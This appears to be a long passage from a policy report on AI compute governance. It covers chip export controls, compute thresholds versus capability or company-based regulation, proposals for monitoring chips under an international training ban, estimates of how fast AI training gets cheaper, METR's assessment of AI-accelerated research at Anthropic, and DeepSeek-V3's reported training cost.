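
Whether this works depends on what limits Huawei, and the evidence suggests that the limit is production capacity rather than a lack of customers. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, according to an analyst quoted by ABC News, and the DeepSeek minutes name capacity as Huawei's main constraint. In that case Huawei still sells everything it can make, and each H200 adds to China's total compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Beijing can also limit imports whenever they threaten its own chipmakers. It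 has been slow to approve the H200, and has given companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba only conditional permission to buy a set amount. Critics may be right that the controls helped Huawei, but it could be too late for chip sales to undo that.

Another option is to ease limits on chips for training and keep them on chips for running models. The reasoning is that efficient methods have made training harder to restrict, whereas serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents takes many chips, however little the model cost to train. A regulator would cap memory speed, which matters most for running models, instead of arithmetic speed. The American rules of 2023 did nearly the reverse, so Nvidia could sell the H20, which has slow arithmetic and fast memory.

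But Chinese chips seem to be most competitive at running models. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now have more than half the Chinese market, while Nvidia dominates the training of the most advanced models. If so, shifting the limits to chips for running models would restrict the chips China can most easily replace and let it buy the ones it has most trouble replacing. That would make sense only if Huawei's production stays too small to meet demand, which depends mainly on the controls on chipmaking machines. Few of these critics discuss those controls.

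## The case for relying less on compute limits, and the case for using them before they fail

The dispute over chip controls is mainly about whether limits on compute hold China back. Two other groups doubt that compute limits can keep working in any country. If training keeps getting more efficient, a fixed limit will eventually stop separating the few developers who can build something dangerous from the many who cannot. One group concludes that governments should rely less on compute limits and instead judge models by what they can do, or regulate the companies that build them, and prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. The other concludes that governments should use the limits now, because they may not work later.

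### What a compute threshold misses

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complained that no government had explained why it chose these round numbers. No model then in use met the American threshold, so the order rested on a belief that larger future models would bring new dangers.

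Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, bases much of her case on small models that beat large ones. Cohere's Aya 23 easily outperformed an older model, BLOOM, despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits better data and techniques that developers apply after the main training run, which add few or no FLOP.

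Most of these comparisons set newer models against older ones, so they show that efficiency improves over time, but not that a developer with little compute can match one with a lot in the same year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument, noting that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against a fixed compute threshold but a weaker one against monitoring the largest developers.

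She also has a more basic doubt about prediction. Formulas called scaling laws relate compute to how well a model guesses the next word, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Many are also based on fewer than 100 models. Code generation is an exception, because it has improved fairly predictably over a ten-billion-fold range of compute. That is somewhat reassuring for officials who worry mainly about hacking, but it does not help governments choose a compute threshold for biological weapons.

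Hooker also shows how easily developers could get around the rules. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the total. Distillation raises a similar problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), like the European Commission, counts the compute of the stronger "teacher" model toward the new model's total. If Moonshot did copy Anthropic's Fable, as the White House alleges, it would have to add Fable's compute, which it probably does not know.

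She proposes a moving threshold, under which regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5–10%. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. The workload would be more predictable than under a fixed threshold. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 165 models by the end of 2028. But under a purely relative rule, a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would eventually drop off the list as better models came out, even though it would be no safer.

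### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Instead of using compute as a proxy for danger, a government could regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. But testers need a model to test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. They add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings regulation.

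Tests can also miss abilities or leave it unclear whether a model has them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers in 2025 could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a capability threshold.

Even a clear result leads to action only if someone has decided in advance what should follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on the same long hacking exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model "High" for hacking risk, added safeguards and restricted some access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, so the result did not trigger a formal procedure. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected partners, though none of its own rules required this.

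Governments have even less control over foreign models. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. If the results had been alarming, neither government could have ordered Moonshot to withhold the weights.

Training compute is a cruder measure than a test, but regulators can ask about it before a training run starts. Heim and Koessler rely on this advantage in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the main defence of thresholds. They use compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and consider it "misguided" to argue over whether capability thresholds are better. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts the filter but objects that it ignores how much better a model performs later, when users spend more compute on running it.

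### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover developers rather than models. Their sample law applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Their main example is SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the more compute it spends on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Caputo (2025) also saw growing evidence that developers were running out of gains from scaling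 up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, rules that assume such scaling would lose much of their basis.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also find training compute increasingly hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used for failed runs, for generating artificial training data, and for any learning a model does after release. If a covered model discovered a much more efficient design, the regulator would also have to decide whether the rules applied to a model that was built on that design and needed little compute to train.

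Spending is easier to check, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A law aimed at companies can also cover risks that do not come from any one model. For example, a developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it.

A company could try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat subsidiaries as one company in such cases, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

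Efficiency is a more serious problem for them. A billion-dollar trigger, like a FLOP threshold, misses a dangerous model that was cheap to build, and it exempts small laboratories that use their chips efficiently. An American law also would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to dangerous models developed behind the frontier. They think limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close cooperation between countries. Their fallback is heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

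American policymakers have not settled on what the law should cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that they contain similar provisions for developers, such as safety plans and risk assessments, but differ in what they govern. According to Lawfare, officials are now considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases based on criteria it has not specified. If so, companies already face something like an unstated capability rule.

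### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

If cheap models will eventually have dangerous abilities, governments can also try to reduce the harm those abilities do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, by analogy with adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. Adaptation takes as given which abilities exist and how widely they have spread, and aims to limit the damage. They cite an estimate by Rahman and colleagues that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues expect that supervising ever smaller developers, perhaps one day including individuals, would be impractical and undesirable.

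"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when each interrupts the harm. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws first. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. A government would have to keep identifying threats, choosing responses and checking whether they helped, since new models would keep changing the threats.

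The reply to fears that attackers will gain most from cheap AI is that, because of the performance effect, the companies with the most compute will have stronger models than the attackers and can use them for defence. Pilz and colleagues add that even if better models stopped bringing much benefit, those companies could still run more copies of their models, or run them faster.

This reply works only while defenders have more compute than attackers. Anyone who accepts it therefore has a reason to support chip controls, which weakens the case for giving up on compute limits.

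Pilz and colleagues doubt that stronger models would be enough in biology, and suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures do not depend on how much compute anyone has, so cheaper training does not undermine them as it does a compute threshold.

Adaptation is slow, however. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested." Researchers are still working out how to measure resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for example, borrows from development studies the idea that a community's resilience depends partly on its human, financial and political resources. An open model such as GLM-5.2 may be only months behind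 the leading models at hacking. Banks and hospitals can install urgent software patches in that time, but they can hardly replace old systems.

### The closing window

The second group also expects compute to lose its value as a means of control, and treats this as a deadline. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. The paper lists the developments that would make a halt impossible and suggests how to prevent them, but it does not call for a halt now.

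He starts from a proposed international agreement to ban training above a set amount of compute. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

The plan concentrates on training because running a model takes far less hardware. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett says that a few chips can then run it. Kimi K3 needs more than a few, but still far fewer than training takes. A government also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted a dangerous model, because training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A ban therefore has to stop such a model from being trained.

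Barnett cites estimates that efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Eventually a developer could train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. If the compute needed kept falling, developers could train the model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work together on one model, would make this possible sooner.

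Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, but each step would mean inspecting more owners. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would no longer work.

Methods like o1's could also weaken a training threshold, because a model trained below the threshold might become dangerous when it reasons for longer. Barnett notes that the longer reasoning could take a lot of compute. In that case, it might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

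He wants governments to start by finding existing chips and requiring new ones to report their location. He also wants them to keep chipmaking concentrated among a few producers, which gives export controls on chipmaking machines a purpose beyond slowing China. His other priorities are technology that can distinguish training from other work, mandatory reports from developers on their models' abilities, and talks with China. Some of the dangers he lists, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, are reversible, but others, including the publication of a training method or the release of a model, are almost impossible to undo.

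### Whether governments could act in time

The technology for monitoring chips may come too late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely, or at least five and a half years in total. On Barnett's figures, the compute needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold sooner than that, in about 13 months at the fastest rate and a little over four years at the slowest.

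Simpler methods could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. But the paper also lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and inspections do not slow that progress.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are less troubled by small clusters. They accept that some unregistered compute would escape control, but expect the most powerful models, which they consider the largest risk, to remain under control. This is good enough if the main danger is always at the frontier, but controlling the frontier only delays the problem if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability.

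Acting early could also be a costly mistake if progress slows. Barnett calls the costs of his proposals relatively small but does not estimate them. Some of the proposals would be useful anyway, since a government that knows where its chips are can also catch smugglers. Others would be harder to justify, such as restricting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and steering them towards renting from large data centres. That would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few cloud providers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also expected efficiency gains to erode compute controls, warned against centralising control in this way.

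Barnett argues that governments shouldn't wait, because nobody can identify a point of no return beforehand. That is probably true, but it would justify acting at almost any time, and it gives governments no way to tell whether they have acted too soon. The argument is more persuasive for the cheap measures than for the expensive ones.

Restrictions on research would be the hardest part to enforce. Barnett thinks a ban on large training runs could not last more than a few months without them, because better methods would keep making the threshold less effective. He would restrict work that makes AI more capable in general or improves distributed training. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state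 that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified laboratories.

Interviews would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett treats that as a future development, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors.

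## How fast AI training is getting cheaper

Allen's claim that DeepSeek was on trend, Amodei's estimates of the American lead and Barnett's closing window all depend on how fast training gets cheaper. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 was a remarkable feat of engineering if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, but it probably used more compute than it should have needed if the figure is near the top. Much of the disagreement is due to researchers measuring different things.

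### Catching up and moving ahead

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of compute. Catch-up may be faster, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the result is possible. Governments need the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a known dangerous capability will spread, while frontier progress matters more for estimating when the leaders will create a new one.

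Catch-up progress is easy to observe, but to measure frontier progress, a researcher would have to know how a 2012 design would have performed with today's compute, and nobody has trained such a model.

The best-fit-line method measures catch-up directly. A researcher picks a test score, lists the models that have reached it, and keeps each one that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the annual reduction in compute. The researcher then repeats this for other scores and averages the slopes. Each line rests on only a few models, so one bad compute estimate can distort it. Some lines imply a 30,000-fold reduction a year, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, which treats them as obvious outliers.

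The statistical method uses ordinary models as well as record-setters. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law. In its simplest form, a model's error in predicting text, L, falls as its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training text, D, increase:

L = A / N^a + B / D^b

The researchers estimated the constants A, B, a and b from the data. They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the actual N and D stay the same. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the two growth rates gives the growth in effective compute, the quantity used in the earlier example of the leader and the follower.

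Applied to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, this method found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. The study also found that larger compute budgets had improved performance more than better algorithms. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and stops before developers began training models to reason at length.

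It also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this makes the estimate too low if laboratories with better methods also use more compute, and too high if they use less. A laboratory like DeepSeek, with good methods and few chips, would make it too high. Anson Ho, who wrote both the newsletter and the 2024 paper, accepts that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's.

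### Threefold, tenfold or sixtyfold

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found an improvement of about threefold a year, but in the cost of running models. They collected the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and October 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition. To remove those effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at little markup because any provider can host them, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in cost was about threefold a year.

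This does not confirm the 2024 result, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by distilling it into a smaller one, even if the original cost no less to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating these two figures and Amodei's fourfold guess as three measurements of one trend. It suggests that Amodei may have counted some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work less efficiently together, and then fixes the problem, it might count the fix as better methods even though it has only restored its earlier efficiency.

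Scher used the best-fit-line method on models released between March 2023 and September 2025, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Across score levels, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted most gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, or a halving about every two months. At the level that GPT-4 was the first model to reach, the reduction was 8.6-fold a year.

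As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about 7.5 months apart. The newer one beat the older with about a tenth of the training compute, roughly in line with the 60-fold rate.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Scher's post that the result depended on a few models whose developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, which made them easy to beat cheaply. Scher reran the analysis without two such models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew that objection. But he still thought the method unreliable, since its individual estimates ranged from almost no progress to savings of many thousandfold a year. He added that developers increasingly tune new models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the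 cost from training to running.

The argument ended closer to agreement than the post's title suggests. Shah thinks threefold is too low for catch-up, and Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho finds some support for his tenfold guess in case studies. For instance, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess could easily change.

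| Source | Period | What it measures | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given error in predicting text | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | Cost of running open models, after removing hardware gains | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given benchmark score | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 3 months |
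| Epoch AI newsletter | Early 2026 | Ho's judgement, including all training compute | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months (2.1 to 12) |

Ho's range is the best for officials to plan with, because it covers all training compute and accounts for the most sources of error. The older interval of 5 to 14 months reflects only the noise in one dataset, not uncertainty about the method, which makes it look more precise than Ho's.

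### Better data and larger training runs

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3 should have used compute roughly a million times more efficiently than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do not differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of the gain comes from data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they use heavily processed or artificial text aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and pay experts to write examples. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He relies on experience and offers few measurements, but he suggests a good experiment, which is to train an old design and a new one on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

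If he is right, the gains are narrower than they look. Llama 2 would probably still answer questions about obscure internet forums better than Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. A rival that has bought or copied excellent coding data could match the leaders at coding but remain well behind in biology. Kimi K3's weak results on government tests of hacking ability would fit this pattern, but could have other causes. Ho thinks the problem calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because some of what models learn does carry over to other tasks.

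The 2024 study implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and added or removed one improvement at a time. Together, the improvements they tested gave only about an eightfold gain, compared with nearly 22-fold if their separate effects had multiplied.

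The larger gains came from methods that help more in bigger training runs. The main one was the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute, as in the experiment described earlier. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data also helped larger runs more. When the researchers extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, these two changes made up 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

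The paper's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the paper extrapolates its results across about five powers of ten in compute. But the basic point holds even if the numbers change. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models, with no new ideas, a researcher comparing those models with LSTMs would still record efficiency gains every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly describes the apparent flow of new methods as one old improvement helping more with each increase in compute.

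Part of the measured efficiency gain over time may therefore come from growing training budgets, so efficiency would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing. This supports Anthropic's view that better methods depend on compute, and weakens the idea that efficiency gains make chip controls pointless. Better data does not depend on scale in the same way. Ho says that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

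According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Nanochat, a small open project, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 in training costs. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The post attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better designs (5-fold) and more efficient use of chips (2.5-fold). The split is a rough guess by a writer who claims no expertise. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or a little less than twofold a year.

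That is well below tenfold, and it concerns a very weak model by today's standards. *The Price of Progress* found a similar pattern in running costs. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. There may be no single rate. If so, a regulator worried about a particular ability needs to know how fast costs fall at the level that ability requires, because the average could mislead.

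### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 in December 2024, 21 months later. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's database of models listed GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and V3 at about 3.4 × 10^24, or about 6.2 times less.

If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell threefold a year, it should have fallen by a factor of 3^(21/12), or about 6.8, over 21 months. The observed drop is very close to that. On its own, it implies a halving time of 8 months, the same as Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023.

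| Assumed saving per year | Predicted saving after 21 months | Compute then needed to match GPT-4 | V3's compute relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.5 times |
| 3-fold | 6.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 times |
| 10-fold | 56-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 times |
| 50-fold | 940-fold | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 150 times |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because V3 was a better model than GPT-4. Amodei judged it close in performance to American models that were 7 to 10 months older than V3 but newer than GPT-4. The last column shows how good V3 had to be to stay on each trend. On the tenfold-a-year trend, it had to be as good as a model trained with 2023 methods on nine times GPT-4's compute, while on the threefold trend it only had to be about as good as GPT-4, a standard it easily met.

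Nobody knows exactly how much better V3 was than GPT-4. If matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken four times GPT-4's compute, then the compute needed fell about 25-fold over 21 months, or a little over sixfold a year. That is roughly twice as fast as the old trend and well inside Ho's range. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is also off by a factor of two in either direction, the simple comparison gives a fall of 1.9-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

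V3 was probably ahead of the trend measured in the 2024 study and roughly in line with researchers' later, faster estimates. Allen was right that a large saving was predictable. An official who had relied on the 8-month figure had some reason to revise it, because it left out better data and training after the main run. Comparing V3's compute with GPT-4's leaves out what either company spent on experiments. The same test on Kimi K3 would need an independent estimate of its compute.

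### What one release can change

A single release is a poor measure of how fast training is getting cheaper. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to reach one of Scher's capability levels. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with, by his estimate, much less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used an enormous amount of compute, not because methods had become many times better in a week. Comparing only those two models would have made training costs appear to be collapsing.

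A worked example shows roughly how much one release should change an estimate. Suppose an official starts from Ho's guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and a rival then releases a model that seems to imply 30-fold a year. Given bad compute estimates, tuned benchmarks and differences between laboratories, it is plausible to assume that the new figure could be off by a factor of five in either direction. The range around Ho's guess is equally wide, so the official should give the two estimates equal weight.

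Because rates multiply, the average should be geometric, which gives about 17-fold. The new 80% range is roughly 6 to 54. If one release could be misleading by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate should rise only to about 14-fold. In both cases the official expects somewhat faster progress but still cannot rule out the old trend or a much faster one.

An official who took the 2024 study's narrow confidence interval at face value would learn far less from the same release, raising their estimate only from 2.8-fold to about 3.2-fold. The release would seem like a freak result, and so would the next one. Overconfidence in an old figure can make an agency ignore a real change, which is a less obvious danger than panicking over a single release.

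More releases would help. Five that each pointed to 30-fold, with independent errors, would move the first official's estimate to about 25-fold. In practice their errors overlap, because analysts use the same few benchmarks and the same database of compute estimates. A release is also better evidence if it comes from a laboratory that analysts were not already watching for its efficiency. Choosing DeepSeek because its model was surprisingly cheap guarantees a high estimate.

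Governments could publish forecasts that give a number and a date, which are more useful than reactions after the event. Scher made such a forecast about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. He predicted that within a year somebody would match it with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold saving. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 12.7-fold saving. Both gave ranges spanning more than a factor of ten, so almost any plausible outcome would leave their disagreement unsettled, but a threefold saving would count against both.

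### Faster progress at Anthropic

These rates describe the past, and there is now evidence that the pace has changed. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

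Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

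Estimates of the pace of AI progress depend on whether they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make that hard to believe. A government that tracks only public releases would therefore be late to notice a change of pace, whether at home or abroad. Forecasters also underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

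There are other explanations for the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, notes in a recent comment that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers with that. Anthropic showed no such jump until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic is getting the same one-time benefit a year late, and the pace of the whole industry has doubled only once. One-time jumps of this size do happen. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis which found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

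METR's researchers, who had internal evidence that this blogger did not, agree that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. The blogger's explanation is weaker for the months since then, but it deserves some weight until more of the evidence is public.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, agrees that Anthropic's progress has accelerated but attributes much of the acceleration to research compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Counting the extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

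METR measured how fast scores were rising, and converting that into a rate at which training gets cheaper requires assumptions. Suppose scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as one of Epoch AI's methods assumes, and that each year training compute grows about fourfold, as it has for notable models, while efficiency improves threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 112-fold a year. If training compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 28-fold. For scores to rise 1.4 times as fast, efficiency would have to improve about eightfold. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times gives efficiency improvements from under fourfold to more than 300-fold a year.

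Nobody should plan around the 300-fold figure, but the exercise shows that a modest change in the pace of progress can mean a very large change in efficiency. The 2012–2023 trend is also a poor guide to 2027, because extending it assumes that people will go on doing the research at the same speed, and Anthropic itself no longer expects that. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

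Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding requires each gain to make the next one faster, and there is little direct evidence of this so far. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

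Faster progress at Anthropic does not necessarily make training cheaper for everyone at the same rate. Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret, so at first they widen its lead. A Chinese laboratory could copy some of the benefit through distillation, or use AI to speed up its own research, which would also require compute for experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with as much research labour as Anthropic but an eleventh of the research compute would make progress on its own at about a third of Anthropic's speed. Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to create roughly that gap in compute.

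## What DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models cost and where their gains came from

Any comparison of V3 with GPT-4 has to rely on DeepSeek's own account of how it trained V3. That account also caused much of the alarm in January 2025, because *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost at $5.576 million, which many people compared with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. But DeepSeek had made clear that its figure covered only one training run, while the billions covered everything an AI company does.

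### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek counted 2,788,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) to train V3 on Nvidia H800s, and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, took 2,664,000 of those hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Post-training and adapting the model to longer documents took the rest.

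The reported number of GPU-hours is plausible. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's size, so V3 fits the usual relation between size and compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, spread over the reported hours, implies that each chip ran at about 22% of its peak speed, which is ordinary for this kind of work. The final run can therefore be explained without assuming that DeepSeek had a secret stock of better chips.

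Such a stock could still have helped with the research that came before the run. DeepSeek's total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the latter being tests that remove one part of a design to see what it contributed. It also excludes salaries. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay there at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even if everyone earned junior pay, a year's wages would total $15 million to $30 million, several times the cost of the run.

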